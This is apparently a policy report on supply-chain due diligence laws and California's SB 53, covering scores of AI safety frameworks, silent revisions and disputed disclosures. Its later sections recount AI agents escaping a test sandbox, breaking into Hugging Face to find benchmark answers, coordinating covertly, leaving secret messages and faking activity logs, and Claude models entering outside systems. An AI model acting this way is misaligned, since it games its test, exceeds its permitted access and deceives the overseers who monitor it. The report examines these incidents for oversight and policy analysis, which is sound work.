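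*German Companies Expect More Red Tape from the Supply Chain Act*, from the Munich economic research institute ifo, reports that 43% of manufacturers expected negative effects from bureaucracy or documentation. According to the science news service idw, the German Business Panel found in 2024 that firms still chose suppliers mainly by price, product features and terms of payment and delivery, and ranked environmental protection and sustainability last. That fits poorly with 22% of affected firms moving their sourcing toward countries with high standards, unless those countries were also attractive on cost.

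### What firms bought

The best evidence on behavior concerns firms that expected to come under the German law but never did. In June 2020 a newspaper published a leaked government plan to cover every firm with at least 500 employees in Germany. The government raised the threshold eight months later. *The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Koetter, Ludolph and colleagues, 2025) uses customs records to compare 330 firms with 500 to 600 employees and 299 firms with 400 to 499. Like the conflict-minerals study, it uses a triple-difference design, with products from lower-risk sectors as the extra comparison.

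In the six months after the leak, the larger firms' average imports of a high-risk product from a given country fell by 12% to 21% relative to the comparison, depending on the statistical controls. (The paper reports up to 23%, but its coefficient of −0.236 converts to 21%.) The firms also became about 3.4 percentage points less likely to import such a product from a given country. Across the whole sample, firms imported in about half of the product, country and period combinations, so if high-risk products were typical, the number of combinations with imports fell by roughly one in fifteen.

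Koetter and colleagues conclude that firms cut ties instead of buying less from each source. The evidence that firms cut ties is stronger than the evidence that they didn't buy less from the sources they kept. Purchases through surviving links fell by an estimated 11%, but the estimate is too noisy to distinguish from zero.

Firms had little time to audit factories in the six months after a leak, and the law was still two and a half years away, which makes it more likely that they withdrew without checking. Small buyers also have little influence over a foreign factory. German firms with fewer than 1,000 employees imported an average of €375,000 a year from high-risk sectors, against €22 million for larger firms. But customs records do not name the foreign supplier, so a firm that dropped only suppliers it already distrusted would look the same as one that dropped suppliers at random. The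 data end in December 2020, so they cannot show whether firms later returned.

*The Limits of Local Laws in Global Supply Chains* (Keilbach, Koetter and colleagues, 2026), the journal version of the study, found the effect mainly among profitable firms that already had several sources for a product. This fits the component model, in which good substitutes encourage withdrawal.

These cuts were too small to produce a clear fall in the average firm's total high-risk imports, which fell by an estimated 9% or so, with a 95% range from a 21% fall to a 6% rise. The firms in the sample imported nearly 100 different products each, so many could truthfully report a partial withdrawal while their overall purchasing barely changed.

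#### National trade figures

German imports from the least developed countries fell by 17.6% over 2023 and 2024, which Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan present as a sign of withdrawal. Total German goods imports fell by 13.2% over the same period, only 4.4 percentage points less. The timing also fits their argument poorly. Imports from the least developed countries fell by 22.4% in 2023 but rose by 6.2% in 2024, when the law was extended to firms with more than 1,000 employees, even though total imports fell by nearly 4% that year.

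Their earlier report looked at German clothing imports, which fell by 14.9% in the first eleven months of 2023. Imports from Bangladesh and Pakistan fell by more than 20%. German consumers' real spending on clothes and shoes hardly changed, so weak demand is not an obvious explanation. But retailers may have been selling off stock, and the report does not compare Germany with EU countries that had no such law. Kolev-Schaefer and Neligan call the trade analysis indicative and "not conclusive".

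The French evidence shows why imports after a law should be compared with the trend before it. Earlier work by Kolev and Neligan used national trade data and linked the vigilance law to a significant decline in trade with low-income countries. In *How Due Diligence Shapes Firms’ Imports*, Marchal, Abdelsalam and Steglich (2026) followed individual French firms and found that covered firms were already reducing imports from high-risk markets before the law. Because the trend continued afterwards, they conclude that the law had no measurable effect on sourcing. A study by Durach and Wang, described by ESCP Business School, found that the number of suppliers stayed broadly stable, although firms could have replaced risky suppliers with safer ones without changing the total.

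### Who asks and who answers

Fewer firms seem to leave weakly governed countries than say they will. In a survey about a year before the German act took effect, 12% of firms intended to withdraw from such countries. Two years later, only 7% said they had done so or still planned to. Some may have found leaving harder than expected. In *Effects of a supply chain regulation* (Kolev and Neligan, 2022), 16% of companies said suppliers from problem countries would be difficult to replace.

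A firm that opposes a law has a reason to overstate its withdrawal from poor countries, because harm to those countries is one of the strongest arguments for repeal. The overstatement may be sincere, as when a manager whose firm left Myanmar after the 2021 coup lists the supply-chain law among the reasons. A firm proud of its compliance program has a reason to overstate its checks on suppliers, and may count a mailed questionnaire as one. The respondents to the German Economic Institute's survey were managing directors, board members or heads of strategy, who may know little about individual suppliers.

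Survey sponsors choose the questions, and many have a stake in the answers. All About Industries' *Bureaucracy drives companies out of Germany* reports that many firms complained about the German Supply Chain Act in an ifo survey on bureaucracy commissioned by the Family Business Foundation. By contrast, JARO Institut's *EU* (2025) summarizes a sustainability institute's survey of 1,350 decision-makers, which concluded that the law works. *Survey on the German Supply Chain Act delivers valuable insights*, by IntegrityNext, which sells software for monitoring suppliers, found that only 16% of companies had full visibility of sustainability risks among direct suppliers, and 7% among indirect ones.

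Campaigners have also collected favorable cases. According to taz, the supermarket chain Aldi compensated workers at a Costa Rican banana supplier after they complained about low wages and harmful practices. Germanwatch and Misereor, whose case collection appears in Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *Germany* (2026), say many companies are systematically addressing such problems for the first time. These cases show that some firms investigate and stay with their suppliers, but not how many do, because campaigners chose them as successes.

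The German Economic Institute's survey has no separate results for AI developers. A similar survey of frontier developers would be hard to use because there are so few of them. One firm's answer could shift a percentage by ten points or more, and readers could guess which firm gave it. The many companies that buy models and datasets would be easier to survey. The most useful questions would be how many suppliers a company had before the duty began, how many it examined and how many of those it kept.

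### Contract cascading

A firm can also pass its duty down the supply chain, a practice called contract cascading. It sends each supplier a questionnaire, or a contract clause guaranteeing that the supplier respects human rights, and files the signed reply instead of checking the supplier itself. The supplier may then send the same form to its own suppliers.

Suppose a company has ten direct suppliers, each with ten suppliers of its own, and 11 of these 110 mistreat workers. Accurate checks would leave the company with 99 suppliers, and withdrawing from the whole group would leave it with none. Cascading could leave it with all 110, each with a signed form. The company's records would show complete coverage and no violations, and an outsider would see that it had kept its harmless suppliers, as a careful company would. To detect cascading, a researcher needs to know how many suppliers failed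 the check and whether anyone compared the suppliers' answers with outside evidence.

The forms suppliers sign have some value, because a supplier that knows it cannot comply may refuse to sign, and one that signs falsely may owe damages. But the worst suppliers have the most reason to lie, and those far down the chain may never face a claim.

The German survey suggests that reporting requests reach many firms, but it doesn't show how many of these requests replace a real check. About a third of firms, and 56% of those with 50 to 249 employees, said they had to report to customers because of the act. The French law has a similar reach. All 20 companies interviewed for SKEMA Publika's *The 2017 French Duty of Vigilance Law*, including some outside the law's formal scope, said it affected them indirectly as partners or suppliers.

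BAFA rejected the practice in its 2023 guidance, saying that a covered firm cannot transfer its statutory duties to suppliers and that a blanket written assurance does not replace the firm's own risk analysis. BAFA now has less opportunity to enforce that position because firms no longer file reports and it pursues only serious violations.

The amended EU directive requires companies to keep their requests for information minimal, targeted and proportionate, especially when the requests go to smaller partners. A company may ask only for what it cannot find out by other means. This should reduce mass questionnaires, but it could also make a genuine check harder when only a small supplier has the information.

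## Scores of what AI developers publish about dangerous capabilities

There are too few frontier developers for surveys to work well, but they publish long documents, which several groups have scored against fixed lists of criteria. Most of the scores cover frontier frameworks, which contain promises about testing rather than test results. A developer can score well for promising to test a model's knowledge of virology, even if it later does the test badly or not at all.

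### Twelve frameworks and 65 criteria

The most detailed scoring comes from the nonprofit SaferAI. Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025), in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, read the frameworks of 12 companies that had promised to publish one at a 2024 AI summit in Seoul. They took their 65 criteria from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power, and grouped them into four equally weighted areas:

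- identification: which dangers the company looks for, including unfamiliar ones
- analysis: how much risk it accepts, and which test results would show that a model exceeds it
- treatment: its safeguards, and how it monitors models and safeguards over time
- governance: who decides, who audits the decisions and what the company publishes

A framework scores from 0% to 100% on each criterion, with 0% meaning that it never mentions the criterion. A firm commitment ("we will") scores higher than a discretionary one ("we may consider").

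| Company | Identification | Analysis | Treatment | Governance | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | 26% | 21% | 41% | 49% | 34% |
| OpenAI | 32% | 28% | 38% | 35% | 33% |
| G42 | 17% | 18% | 24% | 38% | 24% |
| Meta | 23% | 27% | 20% | 15% | 21% |
| Google DeepMind | 22% | 21% | 27% | 12% | 20% |
| Microsoft | 7% | 13% | 28% | 25% | 18% |
| Amazon | 11% | 16% | 23% | 21% | 18% |
| xAI | 22% | 21% | 5% | 16% | 16% |
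| NVIDIA | 14% | 11% | 14% | 23% | 16% |
| Magic | 12% | 14% | 8% | 10% | 11% |
| Naver | 7% | 7% | 8% | 18% | 10% |
| Cohere | 7% | 5% | 12% | 7% | 8% |

The median overall score is 18%. Stelling and colleagues chose a demanding standard and say that low scores may be natural in such a young industry. But a framework that matched the best existing one on each criterion would score 54%, so most companies could promise far more than they do now by adopting what others have already published. G42, an Emirati company, came third, and SaferAI helped write its framework.

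Some of the individual criteria matter more for a reporting duty than the total scores. On publishing and sharing the results of capability tests, Anthropic scored 77%, OpenAI and Microsoft 64% each, and Google DeepMind 43%. Seven of the 12 companies scored 10% or less on how often they would test, and a company without a schedule can postpone or skip a test without breaking a commitment. All 12 scored zero on committing to let outside evaluators publish their findings without interference.

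California's law may encourage vague commitments, because a developer risks a fine if it promises a test every six months and misses one, but risks very little if it only promises to test "as appropriate."

A high score doesn't prove that a company keeps its promises. xAI's framework committed it to sharing evaluation results, but the company released Grok 4 without a model card. The criteria also don't measure quality, so a company earns credit for setting a danger threshold even if the threshold is too high to catch a dangerous model before release. A company could also get a low score despite doing careful work, if its framework doesn't describe that work.

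The ranking also depends on what the researchers assess. Stelling and colleagues looked only at frameworks and put Meta one point ahead of Google DeepMind. AI Lab Watch, a scorecard that covers a wider range of safety practices, gave Google DeepMind 20% and Meta 5%.

### An index of nine companies

The newest broad comparison is the *AI Safety Index* (2026), published in July by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that works to reduce large-scale risks from AI. Seven researchers and governance experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators, using public documents and the companies' answers to a survey. Ten indicators concern information sharing and four concern safety frameworks. The rest cover risk assessment, current harms, governance and plans for controlling extremely capable AI.

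eWeek's *No Major AI Lab Tops C+ in 2026 AI Safety Index* reports that Anthropic came first with a C+, or 2.66 on a scale where an A is worth 4. OpenAI scored 2.28 and Google DeepMind 2.01, while xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral failed. For information sharing, three companies received a B- or better and the other six received a D+ or worse.

Some of that split may reflect how willing companies were to cooperate with the index. NDTV's *Global AI Firms Lag On Safety Measures, Report Warns* reports that Alibaba, xAI, DeepSeek and Mistral did not answer the survey. Mistral, which lets users download and modify its models, said the index did not suit its approach. The overall grade also combines reporting on dangerous capabilities with very different subjects, so a company could raise its grade without testing its models any better.

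SaferAI and the Future of Life Institute both rank Anthropic first and OpenAI second. Their agreement is more convincing because they used different criteria, but both give companies credit for documentation.

The institute's reviewers also concluded that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta had weakened or dropped earlier promises to pause development if their models became too dangerous, according to Axios' *AI companies retreat from safety pledges even as capabilities grow* (2026).

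### Whether compulsory publication changed the documents

The leading developers published frameworks before any law required them to, so the existence of a framework in 2026 is not evidence that the law worked. Changes in the frameworks' content are more informative. Zhu (2026), in *Silent Revision*, tracked 710 commitments through 12 revisions of seven companies' frameworks. For each material change, Zhu checked whether a reader could learn of it from the company's own account of the revision, such as a changelog or blog post.

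The table divides the revisions at 1 January 2026, when California's SB 53 took effect. It omits two small xAI revisions from 2025, which contained ten changes in total.

| Revision | Material changes | Changes the company did not clearly announce | Weakened share of changes to existing commitments |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Before SB 53** | | | |
| Anthropic 1.0 to 2.0 | 79 | 56% | 82% |
| OpenAI beta to 2 | 42 | 57% | 94% |
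| Google DeepMind 2.0 to 3.0 | 32 | 75% | 71% |
| xAI, February to August 2025 | 34 | No account published | 63% |
| **After SB 53** | | | |
| Anthropic 2.2 to 3.0 | 86 | 67% | 93% |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 to 3.1 | 27 | 48% | 38% |
| Meta 1.1 to 2 | 81 | 67% | 46% |
| Microsoft 1 to 2026 version | 21 | 86% | 69% |
| Naver 2024 version to 2.0 | 24 | 71% | 73% |
| xAI, December 2025 to June 2026 | 44 | No account published | 71% |

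When companies did publish an account, they did not clearly announce 64% of the changes. For about half of these, the account mentioned the general subject but not what had changed, and for the rest it mentioned neither. Google DeepMind, for example, had said that a model would cross one threshold if it substantially accelerated AI research, such as by doubling the 2020–2024 pace. The next version dropped the number and the dates, and the announcement said the company had "sharpened" its capability levels.

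About three-quarters of the changes to existing commitments weakened them. Companies did not clearly announce 70% of the weakened commitments, compared with 52% of the strengthened ones. Weakening a commitment doesn't always make the policy worse, since the original may have been impractical, but readers can't judge a change they don't know about.

SB 53 brought no visible improvement. Companies failed to clearly announce 60% of changes before the law took effect and 67% afterwards. The later figure is still 67% without Naver, a South Korean company that the law may not cover. Only Anthropic and Google DeepMind published accounts of traced revisions in both periods, and their figures moved in opposite directions, Anthropic's from 56% to 67% and Google DeepMind's from 75% to 48%. The weakened share fell slightly, from 78% to 72%. There are too few revisions to infer much about the law's effect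 from these differences. European duties had also begun in August 2025, so companies already faced some regulation in the earlier period.

SB 53 seems to have produced some new text. In December 2025, Anthropic published a separate compliance framework whose section on updates follows the law almost word for word. The section also promises a changelog. By July 2026 the changelog described four versions, but Anthropic had withdrawn the first three, so nobody could check the descriptions against them.

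SB 53 also requires a large developer to publish a justification within 30 days of any "material modification" to its framework. Zhu found no explanation for xAI's June 2026 revision, which made 44 changes. The law doesn't define a material modification, so it's unclear whether xAI had to publish one. Anthropic did explain at length why its February 2026 revision removed a promise to pause development regardless of what competitors did, but Zhu found 27 other changes that the explanation didn't mention. Anthropic has published marked-up copies showing every edit for five of its seven revisions, but not for the February 2026 revision, which was its largest.

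Zhu's exact percentages are less reliable than the general pattern. Anthropic's Claude models did much of the coding, and only Zhu checked it by hand. On a sample of 50 commitments, the results from two other Claude models largely matched Zhu's on what had changed, but less so on what the companies had announced. The unannounced share of the sample was 52% and 55% in their results, compared with Zhu's 58%.

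### In-house models and incidents

Nobody outside government can score the quarterly summaries of risks from in-house models, because developers file them confidentially. Developers likewise submit the model reports required by the EU's Code of Practice to the European AI Office. Instead of scoring such documents, researchers have proposed what they should contain.

*What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (Charnock, Moreno and colleagues, 2026) notes that neither SB 53 nor the Code specifies what developers must disclose about in-house use. It suggests 15 disclosures, including how long models work without human direction, what share of changes to the training process an expert reviews, and whether the developer has tried to make a model fool its monitors. Developers would publish summaries and send commercially sensitive details to regulators or trusted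 outsiders. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (Maheshwari, O'Brien and colleagues) proposes a single report format intended to satisfy California, New York and the EU. Developers would write a new report whenever they start using a substantially more capable or riskier model in-house.

Quarterly summaries can easily miss that moment. Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking skills, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it publicly. If a developer started using such a model the day after filing a summary and announced it six weeks later, its next summary wouldn't be due until about seven weeks after the announcement.

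The public could not count incident reports during SB 53's first year either, because California's first summary of them is not due until 1 January 2027, according to Fisher Phillips' *California Lawmakers Pass Landmark AI Transparency Law for Frontier Models*. SB 53 counts a loss of control as a critical safety incident only if it causes death or injury. The limits of this definition became clear in the summer of 2026, when models from OpenAI and Anthropic escaped from test environments and broke into other organizations' systems. Jefferson Public Radio's *Newsom orders California agencies to develop new AI safety plans* (2026) reports that Governor Newsom asked state agencies how to extend the reporting duty to events like these.

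Matias and Zhang (2026), in *Incident Reporting Beyond Frontier Models*, add that after OpenAI's case came to light, developers quickly identified similar incidents at other firms that nobody had discovered or disclosed. If the firms hadn't known about these incidents, a wider definition alone would not have helped. OpenAI has since asked California to require developers to monitor models for such incidents during training and testing, according to Engadget's *OpenAI calls for California to strengthen its AI safety laws*.

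A year after SB 53 passed, the Carnegie Endowment report *Trust but Verify* still treats it as California's choice how detailed frameworks should be and how to sort incident reports by urgency. It also says the state needs to ensure that developers report enough information about serious incidents.

### When companies publish nothing

Scores cover only companies that publish something. Stelling and colleagues list six companies that promised in Seoul to publish a framework but had not done so, including Mistral and the Chinese company Zhipu. Others, such as DeepSeek and Alibaba, never made the promise. An older New York City law on hiring software shows how hard it is to interpret a company's decision not to publish.

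Since July 2023, New York City has enforced Local Law 144, which applies to employers that use automated tools to screen job candidates or employees seeking promotion. An independent auditor must have checked the tool for racial and sex bias within the past year, and the employer must publish a summary of the results and notify candidates that it uses the tool. But the law covers only tools that "substantially assist or replace" human judgment, and each employer decides for itself whether its tool does.

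For *Null Compliance* (Wright et al., 2024), 155 student investigators searched the websites of 391 employers. They found audit reports from 18 employers, about 5%, and notices to candidates from 13.

An outsider can't tell from these numbers how many employers broke the law. If 40% of the 391 used a covered tool, about 156 should have published an audit and only 12% of those did, but if 5% used one, about 20 should have published and 90% did. An employer that published no audit might not use such a tool, might have decided that its tool isn't covered because recruiters have the final say, or might have received a bad audit and then hidden it or dropped the tool. Wright and colleagues call this "null compliance" because someone who finds no audit can't tell whether the employer complied or broke the law.

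Regulators can ask companies questions that outsiders can't, but New York City's consumer and worker protection department asked few when enforcing the city's law on automated hiring tools. A December 2025 audit by the New York State Comptroller found that the department relied mainly on complaints and had received only two. The department had reviewed 32 companies and found one case of noncompliance, while the auditors reviewed the same companies and found at least 17 potential cases. The auditors also made test calls about hiring tools to the city's helpline, and three-quarters of the calls went to the wrong place.

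Frontier developers have less discretion than these employers because the state laws use numerical thresholds for computing power and revenue. But outsiders usually can't see how much computing power went into a model, so they can't tell whether a developer that publishes nothing is below the threshold, reading the law narrowly or breaking it. Illinois plans a register that will show the state which large developers accept that the law covers them, but a company that has decided it is exempt won't appear there.

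### What outsiders found when they checked

Even a detailed document may be wrong. *Why SB 53 Would be Inadequate as a Federal Standard* (2025), by the advocacy group ARI, objects that California has no systematic way to verify compliance and must depend on the press, whistleblowers and the attorney general's suspicions. Brundage and colleagues (January 2026) warned that outsiders lacked reliable ways to judge developers' safety claims. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that outside assessments of whether developers follow their frameworks remained limited, partly because no standard audit existed.

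The few checks by outsiders have found weaknesses. Charnock and colleagues report that David Rein, of the evaluation nonprofit METR, spent three weeks attacking some of the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its in-house AI agents and found several new vulnerabilities. British and American government testers found ways around safeguards at Anthropic and OpenAI after the companies gave them versions the public couldn't use. The companies then used the findings to strengthen the safeguards.

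METR's October 2026 review of Anthropic's risk report went further and assessed Anthropic's published conclusion that, as of July 2026, the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment in its models was low. (A misaligned model pursues goals its developer did not intend.) METR's best guess was that the conclusion was correct, but mainly because the models were not yet capable enough to cause such harm, rather than because of Anthropic's safeguards or training. METR called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and was not confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk.

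That distinction matters because if a model's risk is low due to its limited ability, the same safeguards may not be enough for a more capable successor. Anthropic also withheld some examples from the public version of its report, and METR said these made the company's monitoring look weaker than the public evidence suggested. Scores based only on public versions can miss such evidence. Anthropic came first in both the SaferAI and Future of Life Institute rankings, but METR still found much of its evidence inadequate.

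Outside assessors gained more access in late 2026. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to embedded evaluators in September, according to AI Central's *Safety or Smoke and Mirrors?*. In October, Anthropic announced that it had given six METR staff access similar to an employee's. Anthropic can't veto their reports, but it can require narrow redactions. In November, OpenAI made agreements with METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. They publish independently within an agreed scope, but OpenAI can redact confidential information and ask for delays.

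These terms are a clear improvement on the frameworks that SaferAI scored, none of which promised evaluators freedom to publish. But developers still choose their evaluators and agree the terms with them. An evaluator that wants to keep its access therefore has a reason to soften its criticism, just as some car inspectors pass failing cars to keep their customers. METR's review of Anthropic, however, was not lenient.

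### California's auditors and verifiers

Two laws Governor Newsom signed in September 2026 could make outside checks less dependent on private agreements. Random Lengths News' *California Strengthens Nation-Leading AI Safety Standards* (2026) describes both. SB 813 sets up a framework for independent verification organizations, which can assess AI models and systems for safety and risk. AB 1405 creates a state registry of auditors who check whether AI systems comply with state law, and sets standards for the auditors' independence, transparency and integrity.

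The laws help establish who is qualified to check a developer, but that does not oblige a developer to submit to a check. Newsom's September order asked agencies to recommend how state law could require AI companies to have their frameworks independently verified and to host outside evaluators. The recommendations, published on 18 November, would have the state set minimum safety standards and require independent testing throughout training, development and deployment. They would also widen incident reporting and let the state order the shutdown of a dangerous model.

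A registry could help several customers or regulators rely on one audit, and compulsory testing would make it harder for developers to avoid learning about a danger. AI Central's commentary objects that audits and embedded evaluators require legal and compliance staff, which the largest developers can afford more easily than smaller competitors. It also argues that the proposals current in September did not address the engineering mistakes behind OpenAI's test escape. An auditor who checks only whether a developer followed its own framework could miss those mistakes, unless the framework specifies how to isolate a model during tests.

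## Disputed reports: three OpenAI cases and the first EU inquiries

California does not yet require developers to be audited, but the Midas Project, a nonprofit watchdog, has tried to check OpenAI's compliance from public documents. In February 2026 and again in September, it accused OpenAI of breaking SB 53, and OpenAI denied it both times. In July, OpenAI's models broke into another company's systems during a test, and a California official told lawmakers that the law did not require a report.

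### GPT-5.3-Codex and the disputed safeguards

In early February, OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a model for writing software. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, said it was the first model to reach "high" cybersecurity risk under the Preparedness Framework, the company's main safety policy. A model at that level could help someone do significant harm through cyberattacks. Nolan (2026) reports in *OpenAI disputes watchdog's claim it violated California's new AI safety law* that the policy requires extra safeguards for such models, to stop them from acting deceptively, sabotaging safety research or hiding what they can do. The Midas Project said OpenAI appeared to have broken a commitment that SB 53 had made binding by releasing the model without these safeguards.

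OpenAI replied that the Midas Project had misread the policy, but also called the wording "ambiguous". In the safety report it published with GPT-5.3-Codex, OpenAI had interpreted the policy as requiring the safeguards only if high cyber risk occurs "in conjunction with" long-range autonomy, the ability to work independently for long periods. OpenAI believed that the model lacked this ability and so did not need the safeguards.

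That reply depends on evidence as well as the policy's wording. OpenAI admits it has no definitive test of long-range autonomy. It relied on proxy tests, which measure the ability only indirectly, and on its own experts' judgment. The Midas Project objected that an earlier, weaker OpenAI model had already topped global benchmarks for completing tasks autonomously. Even if a court accepted OpenAI's reading of the policy, it would still have to decide whether the proxy tests were good enough. OpenAI assumed the model lacked the ability because its tests had not found it, whereas a more cautious developer would have kept the safeguards until a test ruled it out.

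OpenAI could have avoided the dispute by rewriting the policy before the release. SB 53 allows a developer to change its framework if it publishes and justifies any material change, as Mondaq's *California Enacts SB-53, Creating New Requirements For Developers* explains. Nathan Calvin, general counsel of the policy group Encode, criticized OpenAI for not updating the policy first and did not find its wording ambiguous. A revision also leaves researchers a dated record. If a developer instead reinterprets its policy in a system card, a reader who checks only the policy will miss the change.

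OpenAI clearly read its duty narrowly in this case, but its motive is uncertain. It was trying to regain its lead in coding models, so it had a reason to avoid delay. However, it had written the policy before SB 53 took effect, and a voluntary policy may well contain loose wording that nobody expected a court to examine. In February, California's attorney general, who enforces the law, would neither confirm nor deny an investigation.

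### The missing risk tiers

In May 2026, OpenAI published a second policy, the Frontier Governance Framework, to meet SB 53's requirements. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California's AI safety law with latest model releases* that the framework commits OpenAI to assessing each new model for four risks and assigning it a tier from one to three for each. The tier determines which safeguards OpenAI applies. The four risks, which include harmful manipulation and loss of control, match those in the EU's Code of Practice, so OpenAI probably wrote the policy with both sets of rules in mind.

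OpenAI then released a preview of GPT-5.6 in June, GPT-5.6 itself in July and GPT-6 Astra in September. The system cards for these three releases should have included a tier for each of four risks, or 12 tiers in total, but they included none. The Midas Project alleged at least three violations. At SB 53's maximum of $1 million per violation, OpenAI would owe up to $3 million if a court counted one violation per release, or up to $12 million if it counted every missing tier.

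OpenAI said it was confident that it complied. It called the Preparedness Framework the foundation of its approach, and said the newer policy explains how its practices align with particular regulations. The system cards contain assessments under the framework, in which OpenAI rated Astra "critical", the highest level, for cybersecurity. A reader could guess from this that Astra belongs in a high cyber tier. But the Midas Project says the framework has no assessment of loss of control, so a reader has no basis for guessing Astra's loss-of-control tier.

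The September allegation is easier to check than the February one, because anyone can search a system card for a tier. If OpenAI never assigned the missing tiers, it broke its own framework. If it assigned them but did not publish them, it may have broken a separate duty to summarize its assessments of catastrophic risk in each transparency report. That duty probably does not cover the manipulation tier, because California's definition of catastrophic risk does not include manipulation, but it would cover a model's evasion of human control. But outsiders cannot tell whether OpenAI disclosed too little, skipped an assessment or failed to coordinate two overlapping policies.

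### How watchdogs find violations

If the Midas Project is right, its cases show that developers sometimes read their duties narrowly or leave out results. They do not show how often this happens, because a watchdog reports only the problems it finds in the documents it examines. Suppose ten developers each publish three system cards in a year, and a watchdog reads only the three from the best-known company. If it finds problems in all three, anywhere from 10% to 100% of the 30 cards could be flawed.

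Watchdogs can also more easily catch a developer that breaks a specific promise than one that made only vague promises. OpenAI may have attracted both accusations because its promises are more specific than its competitors', or because it releases many models and more people read its documents. Public documents rarely reveal that a developer deliberately avoided testing, and nobody files a complaint when a developer checks a model properly. Systematic scores of frameworks compare companies more evenly, but they mostly measure promises.

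### The attack on Hugging Face

GPT-5.6, one of the models without a published loss-of-control tier, was involved in the best-known loss of control so far. In July 2026, OpenAI was testing a version called GPT-5.6 Sol and a more capable unreleased model on a benchmark of hacking skills. OpenAI had switched off the filters that normally block dangerous cyber activity and put the models in a sandbox, an isolated computing environment that was supposed to have no internet access.

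The models found a previously unknown flaw in the sandbox's software and used it to reach the internet. They then broke into Hugging Face, a platform where people share AI models and datasets, to look for the test answers. Hardwareluxx's *EU fordert Auskünfte von OpenAI und Anthropic* dates the start of the attack to 9 July and reports that Hugging Face reconstructed about 17,600 separate actions. About 1,200 agents (running copies of the models that carry out tasks with little human direction) found a message board where they could coordinate, and 700 of them joined the attack, according to Mission Local. Hugging Face said the agents gained access to five customer datasets, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

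Hugging Face announced the breach on 16 July. Five days later, OpenAI said that its models were responsible.

#### Why California did not require a report

On 10 August, Jonathan Snow, a deputy director in the governor's emergency office, told a legislative hearing that the breach "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53. Arnold and Llerena's July comparison of the breach with the law's definition may explain why.

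| Kind of critical safety incident | Additional condition | Hugging Face breach |
|---|---|---|
| Theft of a model's weights, or tampering with them | Death or injury | No reported injury |
| Harm from a catastrophic risk | More than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage | No reported injury, and limited financial harm |
| Loss of control | Death or injury | OpenAI lost control, but no reported injury |
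| Deception of the developer to get round its controls or monitoring | Outside a test meant to provoke the deception, and showing materially higher catastrophic risk | Arguable |

Only the deception category could plausibly apply. In July, Arnold and Llerena could not tell whether the agents had tried to hide what they were doing or had simply used every available means to solve the task. In late August, about two weeks after Snow gave his view, METR and another research group, Redwood Research, published an investigation that makes deception more likely. They found that agents had left secret messages for one another and faked parts of their activity logs.

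SB 53's exception for tests probably does not apply to OpenAI. The law excludes only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior", although Mission Local describes it as covering incidents outside an evaluation. OpenAI was measuring hacking skills in a closed environment. As far as Arnold and Llerena knew, it was not testing whether the models would deceive it or attack a real company.

The condition about catastrophic risk is the hardest to meet. Arnold and Llerena argue that most improvements in capability raise this risk somewhat, and that the breach fell far short of mass injury or a billion dollars of damage. But hundreds of agents attacked a company for about two and a half days without human direction, which resembles the unsupervised cyberattack in the law's definition of catastrophic risk. A state official could reasonably decide either way, so a developer can choose not to report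 such an incident without clearly breaking the law.

New York and Illinois use the same definition, so their laws would not clearly have required a report either. A spokesperson for the emergency office told Mission Local that SB 53 was never meant to make every cybersecurity incident at an AI company reportable. Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with the law.

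#### How voluntary the disclosure was

OpenAI disclosed far more than the date and short summary that SB 53 would have required, and did so publicly instead of filing in confidence. But it did so only after Hugging Face had announced the breach. According to the California Attorney General's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, OpenAI says it learned it had lost control of its agents only when Hugging Face told it about the attack. OpenAI would have found it hard to stay silent once another company was investigating the same event.

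OpenAI also limited the outside investigators to 18 days of activity, from 26 June to 13 July, although it had noticed irregular activity in May. The investigators agreed not to assess how well OpenAI's safeguards had worked or how effectively it had responded. These limits would have mattered if the breach had been reportable, because a regulator applying California's 15-day deadline would have needed to establish what OpenAI knew and when.

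Apparently prompted by OpenAI's announcement, Anthropic searched more than 140,000 of its own test runs and found three cases in which its Claude models had entered other organizations' systems. The models had reached the internet because their test environments were misconfigured, and they got into the systems through weak passwords or access points that required no login. Anthropic published these findings on 30 July, and Meta disclosed similar incidents around the same time. The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* reports that none of these events triggered California's law.

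Anthropic's search is a good example of case-by-case verification because the company examined its records and published unfavorable results. Less encouragingly, Anthropic found the incidents only after the press had reported on a competitor's models.

### Why OpenAI asked for a stricter law

In August, OpenAI asked California to require developers to monitor their models for incidents like these during training and testing. Engadget quotes the company as saying that SB 53 should "be amended to expand safeguards". The Next Web's headline describes SB 53 as a law that OpenAI once fought, but Mission Local records OpenAI's opposition to SB 1047, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. SB 1047 would have required annual outside audits and a way to shut models down. Its author, Scott Wiener, believes it would have covered the Hugging Face breach.

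A company might ask for more duties so that its competitors have them too. Arnold and Llerena note that when reporting is voluntary, companies that share information attract more scrutiny than less cooperative ones. OpenAI had already admitted to a serious incident, so it stood to gain from a law that made other developers look for and report their own incidents.

Cost could be another reason. OpenAI was already isolating its test environments more strictly and adding monitoring, so a legal duty to monitor might cost it little more, while a smaller company might have to build the systems from scratch. OpenAI may also have expected lawmakers to act after the breach and wanted to influence the result. Or its managers may have decided that the danger was real and that competition would make it hard for any one company to slow down to address it.

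Each of these motives could lead to the same public statement. A better test of OpenAI's motives would be its response to a proposal that would burden it more than its competitors. Such a proposal might require companies to disclose past incidents in full, or impose heavier duties on those that have already lost control of a model.

The November recommendations produced under Governor Newsom's September order went further than OpenAI's request for monitoring by including a state power to shut down dangerous models. Wiener and the lawmakers who wrote the New York and Illinois laws called on companies to agree among themselves on the pace of development and let outsiders verify it. KTVU's *Lawmakers call on AI companies to establish safety pact* (2026) quotes their explanation that AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act.

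### California's lawsuit

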